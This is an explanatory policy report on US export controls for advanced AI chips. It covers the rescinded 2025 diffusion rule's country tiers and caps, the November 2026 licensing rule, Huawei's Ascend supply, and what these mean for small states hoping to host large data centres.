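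According to the South Korean *Electronic Times* (2026), BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting designs into separately packaged chips below the limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. The November 2026 rule therefore removes the transistor-count routes for designers that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

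| Way to overcome the presumption | Under the January 2025 rule | For a Malaysian-owned designer in Malaysia since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has put the designer on its approved list | Available | Available, if BIS accepts its application |
| The designer is "authorised": it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, and reports through its foundry | Available | Not available, because Malaysia is in neither group |
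| The foundry packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Available | Closed |
| An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count | Available | Closed |

The approved list is hard for new chip designers to join. The 33 designers BIS first approved include Nvidia, Apple, Sony and Taiwan's MediaTek, but none from Southeast Asia, the Gulf or Latin America. An applicant needs at least credible plans to make a chip, and officials consider its compliance record, its safeguards against diversion and its home country's export controls. The list of approved packaging companies is a little broader and includes KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. Under the rules in effect since November, those two can vouch for an American designer's chip but not for one designed in their own countries.

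A Portuguese designer has more options, though one of them, authorised designer status, will soon be more limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a cut-off date for authorised designers from April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days from the date it applies for the approved list. Failing to overcome the presumption also has milder consequences for a Portuguese company. The foundry has to treat the chip as controlled, but it can normally send a controlled chip to Portugal without a licence because the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement is gone.

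Foundries may turn away more customers than the rule requires. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that TSMC has halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. TSMC also looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. A new Malaysian chip company with foreign investors and no sales history would attract attention under those checks even if everything it told TSMC were true.

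### What Huawei can supply

China is the only source of AI chips that doesn't depend on an American company or a US licence for each sale. Its main supplier is Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is half the speed of an H100 and a fifth of a B300's, so a frontier chip volume of one million H100-equivalents would take about two million Ascend 950s. The roadmap listed the next chip, the Ascend 960, at twice the 950's speed, roughly level with the H100. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the 960 goes on sale in 2027, five years after the H100 came out.

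Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together in what it calls SuperPods. A buyer with plenty of electricity could accept the higher power use, but needing more chips makes the shortage worse. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Even if each die did the work of a whole Ascend 950, the total would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, less than one frontier site needs. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 also points to a severe shortage. Allied controls contribute to the shortage because Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's best machines and Huawei can't freely buy Korean HBM, though it has started to make its own memory.

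Chinese customers want most of what Huawei makes. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in September that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though Huawei admits that Nvidia's market share there is hard to measure. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, told investors he expected Huawei's first training chips for DeepSeek no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026. If DeepSeek has to wait, a ministry in a small country probably can't expect to get hundreds of thousands of chips.

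The evidence of exports is thin, and most of it concerns plans:

- **Malaysia:** In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a deployment of 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the announcement within days. Malaysia was weighing Huawei chips again in September 2026, for a $494 million sovereign AI project, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*.
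- **South Korea:** Huawei was reportedly preparing its first AI chip launch there for the fourth quarter of 2026, as Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, wrote in July.
- **Latin America:** Huawei was only considering a deployment in June, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
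- **Egypt:** The Straits Times names it, with Malaysia, as a market that Huawei is exploring.

### The US warning about Ascend chips

A host that finds a Huawei supplier still has to consider US law. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. BIS first said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks of using them.

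The narrower version is based on how Huawei gets its chips made. Chinese designers of advanced chips generally depend on American software or on factories with American equipment, and BIS considers it likely that someone in that process broke US rules. The guidance gives the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. Anyone who buys, uses or services such a chip without BIS's permission may be dealing in illegally made goods, which the EAR forbid. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities. The guidance's reasoning covers any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. It doesn't name the Ascend 950, but that chip's TPP of about 8,000 is well above the main threshold.

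This is a warning about legal risk, and a foreign government could still argue that a particular chip was lawfully made. The US would also find it hard to punish a purely local buyer with no American business, but most hosts aren't in that position. A data-centre company that runs Ascend chips in one building and wants Nvidia chips for another could lose its American supply if BIS put it on the Entity List.

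### Do US limits push hosts toward China?

Nvidia and other critics of tight controls argue that countries that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that Huawei will use the revenue to catch up. Malaysia's interest in Huawei's Ascend chips gives this argument some support, since a government would be unlikely to consider a slower chip that Washington has warned about if it were sure it could get faster American ones.

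Huawei couldn't supply a frontier site abroad without taking most of a year's production away from Chinese customers. Such a site needs 400,000 B300s. At $20,000 each, the whole budget of Malaysia's sovereign AI project would buy fewer than 25,000, about 6% of what a frontier site needs. Huawei could plausibly fill an order for 25,000 chips, and they might be good enough for government chatbots and other services that run existing models.

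The November rule may even reduce Chinese exports for a while. Some Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times. If they lose that access, and Chinese AI companies also lose rented computing power abroad, both will need more chips from Chinese factories. The critics' argument would be much stronger if Huawei could expand production faster than Chinese demand grows. A host planning a data centre for 2029 has more reason to take that argument seriously than one that needs chips in 2027.

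## Country tiers and caps: the diffusion rule of January 2025

Huawei can't yet fill a frontier-sized order abroad, so a small state's access depends mostly on how many American chips Washington will let it have. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to settle that for every country at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, capped most countries' supply of AI chips. BIS never enforced it, but it is still the most detailed plan for rationing chips by country. Its figures show how much computing power American officials were willing to allow in a state they neither distrusted nor counted among their closest allies.

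### Three groups of countries

The diffusion rule extended the existing licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. BIS then created exceptions that were more generous for some countries than for others.

The rule required almost no licences for chips sent to a favoured group of 18 countries and territories: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could buy any number of chips if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in the group or in the United States. It had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training frontier models, without BIS's permission. The certificate had to go to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about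 16,000 H100s.

BIS said it chose these countries because their governments had taken measures to stop diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for the embargoed countries in Group D:5 and for Macau, and applied the same presumption to their companies' subsidiaries in all other countries.

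All remaining countries fell into a middle group, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called "all other countries" to distinguish it from the "whitelisted" and "prohibited" groups. Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, a blog post for a shipping company, put its size at around 150. Crouse (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*, names India, Switzerland and Mexico among its members. It also included Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, the Gulf monarchies, and Poland, Portugal and every other EU member outside the ten on the favoured list. Nearly every small state that hoped to host a large data centre was in this group.

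### How a middle-group state could get chips

The rule gave the middle group of countries several ways to obtain chips, each with its own limit. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s, the standard chip when BIS wrote the rule, and B300s, a current chip.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | 450 |
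| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government signed an agreement | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP per company per country | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion TPP | 270,000 | 71,200 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 | 84,400 |
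| Universal validated end user | 7% of the owner's computing power in one country, 25% in the whole group | varies | varies |

The odd-looking TPP figures all come to round numbers of H100s, so the drafters probably chose the number of chips first.

Under the low-volume exception, a university or hospital could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's signed statement within 30 days. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent, so a corporate group couldn't get more by ordering through several subsidiaries. These chips didn't count against the country's allocation, which covered only licensed chips.

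**Ordinary licences.** For larger orders, sellers could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for licences, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached 790 million TPP. After that it would apply a policy of denial. This cap covered all three years together and counted only chips in place, so a country could replace chips that failed or left the country. Chips delivered before 2025 didn't count. Applicants had to attach a real purchase order, and a licence would normally last one year instead of the usual four. These conditions would have made it hard to reserve a share of the allocation for a speculative project. BIS set up a public dashboard showing how much of each allocation remained.

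The US government could raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if that country's government gave suitable assurances about protecting the chips. BIS created a list for such countries, but it contained none when BIS published it. A seller could request a higher limit for a country in its licence application, and was supposed to name officials there whom the US government could call.

A company that owned AI chips could ask BIS to approve it in advance as a **national validated end user** for a particular country. Once approved, it had its own cap there, which rose each quarter from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. Several companies could hold this status in the same country, each with a full cap, and none of their chips counted towards the country's own cap of 790 million TPP. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries could apply.

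Companies headquartered in the United States or the favoured group could apply for universal validated end user status, a single approval covering data centres almost anywhere. Approved companies had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. They could put no more than 25% of their total AI computing power in countries outside the United States and the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

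An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of three million H100s could have put 7% of them, or 210,000, in Portugal, more than four times Portugal's ordinary allocation. But it could have done this in only three middle-group countries, because that would have used 21% of its chips and left only 4% of the 25% it could place across the whole group. Small states would have had to compete for the company's chips as well as for approval from Washington.

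The rule's text was ambiguous about how to treat an American company that wanted a site in Portugal but hadn't been validated. One paragraph gave the company a presumption of approval because it was headquartered in the United States, but the next put it under Portugal's allocation because the site was there. BIS's explanation of the rule points to the first reading, under which the allocations would have limited mainly companies from the middle group of countries.

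### Conditions for validated companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security set detailed conditions for the larger quantities in a supplement to the rule. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Each site needed a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to track chips in transit, report losses within 30 days and account for every installed chip twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could show that the chips hadn't left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby.

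Other conditions concerned China. A validated company could have no ties to the Chinese military, and it had to report nearly all investment from D:5 countries. If its shares traded mainly on an exchange in a favoured country, it could leave out stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. It had to end its reliance on advanced chips and networking equipment from D:5 companies, and bar anyone who had worked for a D:5 government, army or intelligence service from entering the data centre unescorted. A Gulf or Southeast Asian operator with Huawei equipment in its network would have had to replace some of it before applying.

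Under the supplement, national status also required an arrangement between the host government and the United States. If either side withdrew, BIS could cancel the status and stop universal validated companies from operating in that country. The main text provided only that the US government "may" seek assurances before approving a company. Under either version, a host government in a dispute with Washington could have lost most of its future supply, including chips for American-owned sites.

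Even a validated company needed BIS's permission to train a controlled frontier model in a middle-group country. Without that permission, a host could still have had a very large data centre, but only for running other people's models and training smaller ones.

### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule also introduced the first US export controls on AI models, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. The controls applied to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove the developer's safeguards.

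BIS created a new export control entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, if the developer had kept the weights private. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, with a presumption of denial outside the favoured group. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US law.

BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights ("open-weight" models), because it judged that the benefits of openness still outweighed the risks and knew of no open model trained with 10^26 operations. It also exempted any private model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal it. The control would have covered fewer models each time someone published a better open one. Developers could also retrain an open model without bringing it under the control, as long as the retraining used no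 more than 25% of the total training operations or 2 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

For a host state, the data centre's ownership mattered most. In Brazil, for example, a company from the United States or another country in the favoured group could store controlled weights in its own data centre if the site met the main security conditions, but a Brazilian company could not. Brazilian customers could still use the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on that.

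One security condition required developers to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that could reach the model weights. If a thief could extract the whole model within six months at the permitted speed, the connection could offer only a narrow, reviewed set of functions. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a one-terabyte model this restriction would apply from roughly 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

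### A cluster of 100,000 chips

A middle-group state might have wanted a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the world's largest in September 2024. Such a cluster would have a combined TPP of 1.58 billion with H100s or 6 billion with B300s.

| Route | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | Only if 59 unrelated buyers pooled a year's purchases | Only if 224 did |
| Ordinary licences | Half of the cluster | 13% of it |
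| Ordinary licences with an agreement | Almost all of it, if nobody else in the country needed a licence | 26% of it |
| National validated end user | One company, from the last quarter of 2025 | Two companies, from mid-2026 |
| Universal validated end user | An owner with 1.4 million H100s worldwide | An owner with 1.4 million B300s worldwide, or the equivalent |

In 2025, a government could have obtained its cluster by signing an agreement with the United States and using the doubled allocation for a single project. By 2026, the same agreement would have covered about a quarter as many chips, because the cap was set in total processing performance (TPP) and newer chips have more TPP each. If the next generation doubles the B300's TPP, a country's ordinary allocation would fall from 13,200 B300s to 6,600 of the new chips.

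Although each B300 does more work than an H100, the allocation would still have lost useful computing power. TPP counts the B300's speed at 4 bits, which is of limited use in training. At 8 bits, 13,200 B300s do the work of about 33,000 H100s, so measuring the allocation in TPP would have removed about a third of the original 50,000.

BIS meant the national ceilings to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models. It underestimated how fast those clusters would grow. The ceiling for late 2026 would allow 71,200 B300s, equivalent to about 178,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the largest site passed that level in the spring of 2025, so the gap would now be more than 18 months.

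A full frontier chip volume, about 400,000 B300s or 24 billion TPP, would have been out of reach for nearly everyone in the middle group. At the end of 2026, reaching it in one country would have required six national validated companies, each using its whole ceiling. A single universal validated owner would have needed about 14 million H100-equivalents worldwide to reach that volume in one country, nearly as many as Epoch AI counted in existence in January 2026.

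The percentage limits became outdated more slowly than the fixed ones because they grew with the owner's total computing power. They also favoured the biggest companies. Over time, the best way for a small state to get more computing power would have been to attract Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### The case for limits

Earlier controls rested on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. The diffusion rule added a concern about large numbers of chips anywhere. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that future models could help people without expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Training such models takes large clusters, and clusters are easier to control than software. If the largest clusters stayed in low-risk places, officials would have time to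 learn what each generation of models could do before it spread.

BIS also said that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was needed. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where the chips were going.

These arguments support licences, inspections and security standards more clearly than they support a cap. If a data centre in Portugal is well guarded and reports on every chip, it isn't obvious why 60,000 H100s there are more dangerous than 50,000. BIS defended the caps partly as an incentive for companies to accept the security conditions, since validated companies could have more chips. Governments had a similar reason to sign agreements.

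The diffusion rule also had an economic motive. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential not to "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power at home fits this aim better than it fits the worry about smuggling. A host state could reasonably conclude that it faced a limit partly because Washington wanted data centres built in the United States.

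Anthropic, the American AI developer, supported the rule but wanted parts of it tightened. In April 2025 it asked the government to lower the limit on purchases without a licence, since a smuggler could set up many small companies and order just under 1,700 H100s through each. Counting orders by ultimate parent company wouldn't have stopped this if the companies had no visible connection. Anthropic also proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres get more chips through government agreements.

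### Objections from companies

On the day the rule was released, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "misguided", said officials had drafted it in secret, and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The last point was weak, because the rule widened an existing exception so that companies could ship chips without a licence to any country outside Group D:5 and Macau, provided the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres.

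Nvidia and others also warned that limits would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. Huawei's shortage of chips makes that unlikely for frontier clusters, but a Chinese company might one day be able to fill an order equivalent to 13,200 B300s. The rule partly addressed this risk by requiring validated companies to give up advanced Chinese chips, which would have discouraged operators from buying from both sides.

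Cloud companies disagreed about how much harm the rule would do. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, predicted that it would shrink the world market for American chip firms by 80% and hand that market to China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rule's text, which left sales within the United States and to the favoured group almost unrestricted. The United States alone has most of the world's AI computing power. Oracle had a particular reason to worry, though, because it was building large sites in Southeast Asia, and a cap of 7% of a company's worldwide computing power allowed it much less than it allowed Microsoft.

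Microsoft said at first that it could meet the security standards and still serve its customers. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new Trump administration to keep those standards but drop the numerical limits. He argued that middle-group countries would lose confidence in American supply and look elsewhere. BIS had published its figures three years ahead to give buyers certainty, but it set none for the years after 2027. A government deciding in 2025 whether to build power lines for a data centre opening in 2028 could not have known how many chips it would be allowed.

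### Objections from allies

The European Commission objected on 13 January. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the rule's restrictions on some member states and their companies, and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Placing member states in different tiers was awkward for the EU because most controlled goods can move between them without a licence. Under the rule, a German dealer would often have needed a US licence to send a server to Poland.

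Poland, which held the presidency of the EU Council at the time, also objected that it was a NATO member with thousands of American troops on its territory, yet for chip purchases it was in the same group as countries with no US alliance. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was in that group too. Both countries apply the same EU export regulation as Germany, so their written law can't explain why the rule treated them differently from Germany.

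BIS could reply that each member state enforces the regulation itself and that some do it better than others. Its second test, whether local companies would use AI in the common interest, also let it favour countries with larger technology and defence industries. But the rule contains no assessment of individual countries, so neither Poland nor Portugal could tell what it had to improve. The practical answer to both countries was that the limits were generous and that an agreement could double them. This was true given their needs in early 2025, but would not have been true given Portugal's plans for 2027.

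The rule was mainly a problem for research in Switzerland. The national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips with about the same TPP as the H100. The rule did not affect Alps because it was in place before 2025. A successor with the same number of H100-class chips would have needed a licence and used about a fifth of the national allocation, and one with newer chips would have used more. Swiss companies with large orders would have had to share what remained.

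Israel had a different concern because Nvidia employs thousands of people there, many of them designing networking chips, and they need advanced hardware for their work. BIS had partly addressed this with a manufacturing exception, which let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, make or store such products. These chips didn't count towards any national limit, but the companies couldn't use them to train AI models. The exception would therefore have helped Israel's chip designers but not its AI developers.

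### Where the caps would have bound

The table roughly tests the caps by comparing them with sites that companies have since built or planned, using Epoch AI's capacity estimates. The lower TPP figure assumes that a site uses H100s, and the higher figure assumes B300s. The last column shows how much computing power a universal validated owner would have needed worldwide to stay within the 7% limit.

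| Site | H100-equivalents | TPP (billions) | Ceiling for one national validated company (billions) | Owner's worldwide total needed for the universal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, Portugal, April 2026 | 32,000 | 0.5–0.8 | 2.7 | 460,000 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia, May 2026 | 84,000 | 1.3–2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 million |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia, April 2026 | 280,000 | 4.4–6.7 | 2.7 | 4 million |
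| Stargate UAE, December 2026 (projected) | 250,000 | 4.0–6.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 million |
| Sines, Portugal, September 2027 (projected) | 470,000 | 7.4–11.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 million |

Only the first phase at Sines would have fitted within an ordinary national allocation of 0.79 billion TPP, and it could have used almost all of Portugal's. Batam would have needed a validated owner. The Malaysian campus was far too big for one national validated company, and the Emirati site would have been near or over the limit for one. G42, the Emirati site's owner, couldn't have used the universal route because it isn't from a favoured country.

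The planned expansion at Sines would have been the hardest case for Washington to defend. Start Campus owns and develops the site, and the British company Nscale installs and runs the chips there for Microsoft. Nscale and Microsoft both come from countries that BIS trusted most. If Nscale owned the chips, it would have exceeded its national ceiling in Portugal, and it is far too small to qualify for the universal route. Microsoft could have owned them, but only if it had about 6.7 million H100-equivalents in total. Microsoft could also have applied for an ordinary licence and relied on the more generous reading of the ambiguous paragraphs.

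These companies made their plans without the caps, and under the rule they might have divided the sites among several owners or moved some of them to Spain or Norway. The caps would not have constrained most countries. The ITU counts more than 150 with no AI data centres of this kind, and 50,000 H100s would have been a large addition for any of them. The caps would have affected perhaps a dozen states that had cheap power, willing investors and ambitions to become regional hubs, and these states were also the most likely to complain.

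### How the rule ended

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, promised a new approach based on working with trusted foreign countries. The administration had no replacement ready and instead began negotiating with individual governments, with the Gulf states among the first to benefit.

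The rule stayed in the published regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed most of it on 19 November 2026. The bureau removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the national allocations, and the low-volume exception.

BIS kept the manufacturing exception as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, Morrison Foerster notes. The exception matters to countries such as Malaysia that package chips or assemble servers for foreign customers, because their factories handle many more AI chips than their data centres use.

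Portugal gained from the change. Whether Malaysia gained is less clear, because it no longer has a cap but most of its buyers need licences. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian buyer could at least have looked up how many chips BIS was willing to approve.

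## Which destinations need a licence now

Since 19 November 2026, a country's access to AI chips has depended on which US lists it is on. Most small states are on none. A buyer there can order any number of accelerators without a US licence, provided its parent company isn't from China or another embargoed country and it doesn't rent too much computing power to companies from those countries. The US does require a licence for about 50 destinations, including the Gulf monarchies, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, where developers have been keen to build.

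### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the current rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS skipped the usual public comment period before issuing it, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can then amend the rule, but has no deadline for doing so.

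The Bureau of Industry and Security made clear that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A host government that wants it changed may therefore have to persuade others besides the agency that issued it.

Sellers with orders in progress had little time to adjust. The rule gives 90 days to get the new licences only to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers or others from embargoed countries, although Johnson reports that these sellers have 90 days too. Morrison Foerster describes a separate, conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. A Malaysian company whose servers were still in a Taiwanese warehouse on 19 November would normally have needed a licence before the servers could leave.

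### The country groups

The EAR sort countries into groups. Group A holds members of international export control regimes and other partners. Group D holds countries of concern, in five columns: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). An advanced AI chip needs a licence to go to Macau or any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5. Taiwan is only in D:3, so a chip going there doesn't need one.

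The requirement dates from 2023. The diffusion rule replaced part of it with a worldwide requirement, and the November rule restored it as the written law. BIS has always exempted countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners. The exemption mainly helps Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, lists 47 countries and territories in at least one D column. Excluding Taiwan and Israel leaves 45. The United Arab Emirates, which has special treatment, and the five countries added in November bring the total to 51.

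BIS didn't design these columns for AI. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in D:3 and D:4, and their buyers need a licence for AI chips because D:4 covers missile technology. Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and the Central Asian republics are in D:3 and D:1, which consists largely of current and former communist countries. A small state can therefore lose easy access to chips for reasons that have little to do with the security of its data centres.

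Until November, the published law was stricter than what BIS enforced. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, and limited the requirement to the D groups only for a weaker class of chip. BIS had said it would apply the D-group limit to both classes, and an Icelandic company that bought B300s that month was relying on that promise. The November rule has since written the limit into law for both classes.

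### The five added countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are in none of the Country Group D columns, so BIS had to add them by name. Singapore is even in Country Group A:6, the group that exempts Israel.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the risk of diversion as its reason, but called that risk "higher-than-normal" in its summary of the rule and "unacceptable" in the background section. A country's risk could easily be higher than its neighbours' and still be acceptable, so a government that wants to get off the list would need to know which description it has to disprove.

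The new licence requirement doesn't apply to chips for the five countries if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Oracle can therefore keep adding chips to its site in Batam, Indonesia, without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor that orders the same servers from the same dealer needs one. The exclusion covers only these five countries, so an American company building in Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan can't use it.

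This makes some sense as a way to prevent diversion, because US officials can investigate and fine an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones that have done nothing wrong.

The Commerce Secretary can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) calls the Secretary's discretion over buyers "wide".

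### Working through a sale

For a chip above the control thresholds, a seller can work through three steps:

1. **Destination.** A licence is necessary for D:1, D:4, D:5 and Macau, apart from countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. The Emirates have their own list of approved buyers. The five added countries need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale.
2. **Headquarters.** A licence is necessary in every country if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
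3. **Use.** A licence is necessary in every country if the seller knows that the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. The Entity List and the controls on military uses also still apply.

If none of these steps leads to a licence requirement, the seller can ship. The table shows the result of the first two steps for five possible hosts.

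| Host | Country groups | Locally owned buyer | American-owned buyer | Chinese-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | A:1 to A:5 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Singapore | A:6, and added by name | Licence | No licence if the seller reports | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| United Arab Emirates | A:5, with special conditions | Licence unless on the approved list | Licence unless on the approved list | Licence |
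| Georgia | D:1, D:3 | Licence | Licence | Licence |

**Iceland** gained the most from the end of the diffusion rule. An Icelandic company can now order a frontier-scale volume of chips without a licence. The rule's ordinary allocation would have capped the whole country at about 50,000 H100s. The company would still need electricity, money and a supplier with chips to spare, and the seller would have to check who its customers were.

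**Singapore** is an easier place for an American cloud company to expand than for a local start-up. A Singaporean company could rent space and power to an American firm that owns the chips, which would avoid the destination licence but leave the American firm in control of the hardware. A joint venture is riskier, because if the Singaporean partner is the ultimate parent, American investors lower down in the group don't make the venture American.

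Exporters need a licence to sell AI chips to any buyer in **Saudi Arabia**, including American ones. The same was true of the **Emirates** until July 2026, when BIS moved them from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the same rule kept the licence requirement for AI chips unless the buyer and all the end users are on a list of approved entities, although some press reports described the move as the end of licensing.

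That list covers Emirati government agencies, eight named American AI companies with their local subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. A company that wants to join has to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to consider the request and five more to notify the company.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. It ends after 270 days unless they become "US companies", a term the rule doesn't define. Global Trade Alert's *Enhanced export licensing treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the end date as 6 April 2027. Most of the chips planned for G42's Stargate UAE site would arrive after that date.

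Exports to Georgia and its neighbours in the Caucasus and Central Asia need a licence for every buyer, and the exclusion for American companies does not apply there. Turkey is in A:5 and in no D group, so a developer could avoid the requirement by moving a project a few kilometres across the Georgian border. But countries in D:1 can still get chips. The cloud company Firebird said in late 2025 that it had US approval to bring Nvidia chips to Armenia.

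### How long a licence takes

In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes to complete, not counting the work of gathering evidence about the buyer. Under a long-standing executive order, BIS and the departments it consults then have 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president. Some delays don't count towards the 90 days, including time US officials spend waiting for assurances from another government, so a large order that depends on such assurances can take much longer without anyone missing a deadline.

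In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS took an average of about five weeks to process a licence application, across all types of goods. Processing became much slower in 2025. In August of that year, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had stalled thousands of applications, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. The November 2026 rule adds five large markets to this workload.

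Delay sets back a host more in AI than in most industries. The largest AI site doubles in size about every seven months, so if a licence arrives seven months late, the host's site will be half as large relative to the leader as its owner planned, even if BIS approves every chip.

How BIS reviews an application also depends on why the licence is needed. BIS's 2023 rule favoured most buyers, but BIS still presumes denial for Chinese-owned ones. When a data centre needs a licence because of its Chinese customers, BIS decides case by case.

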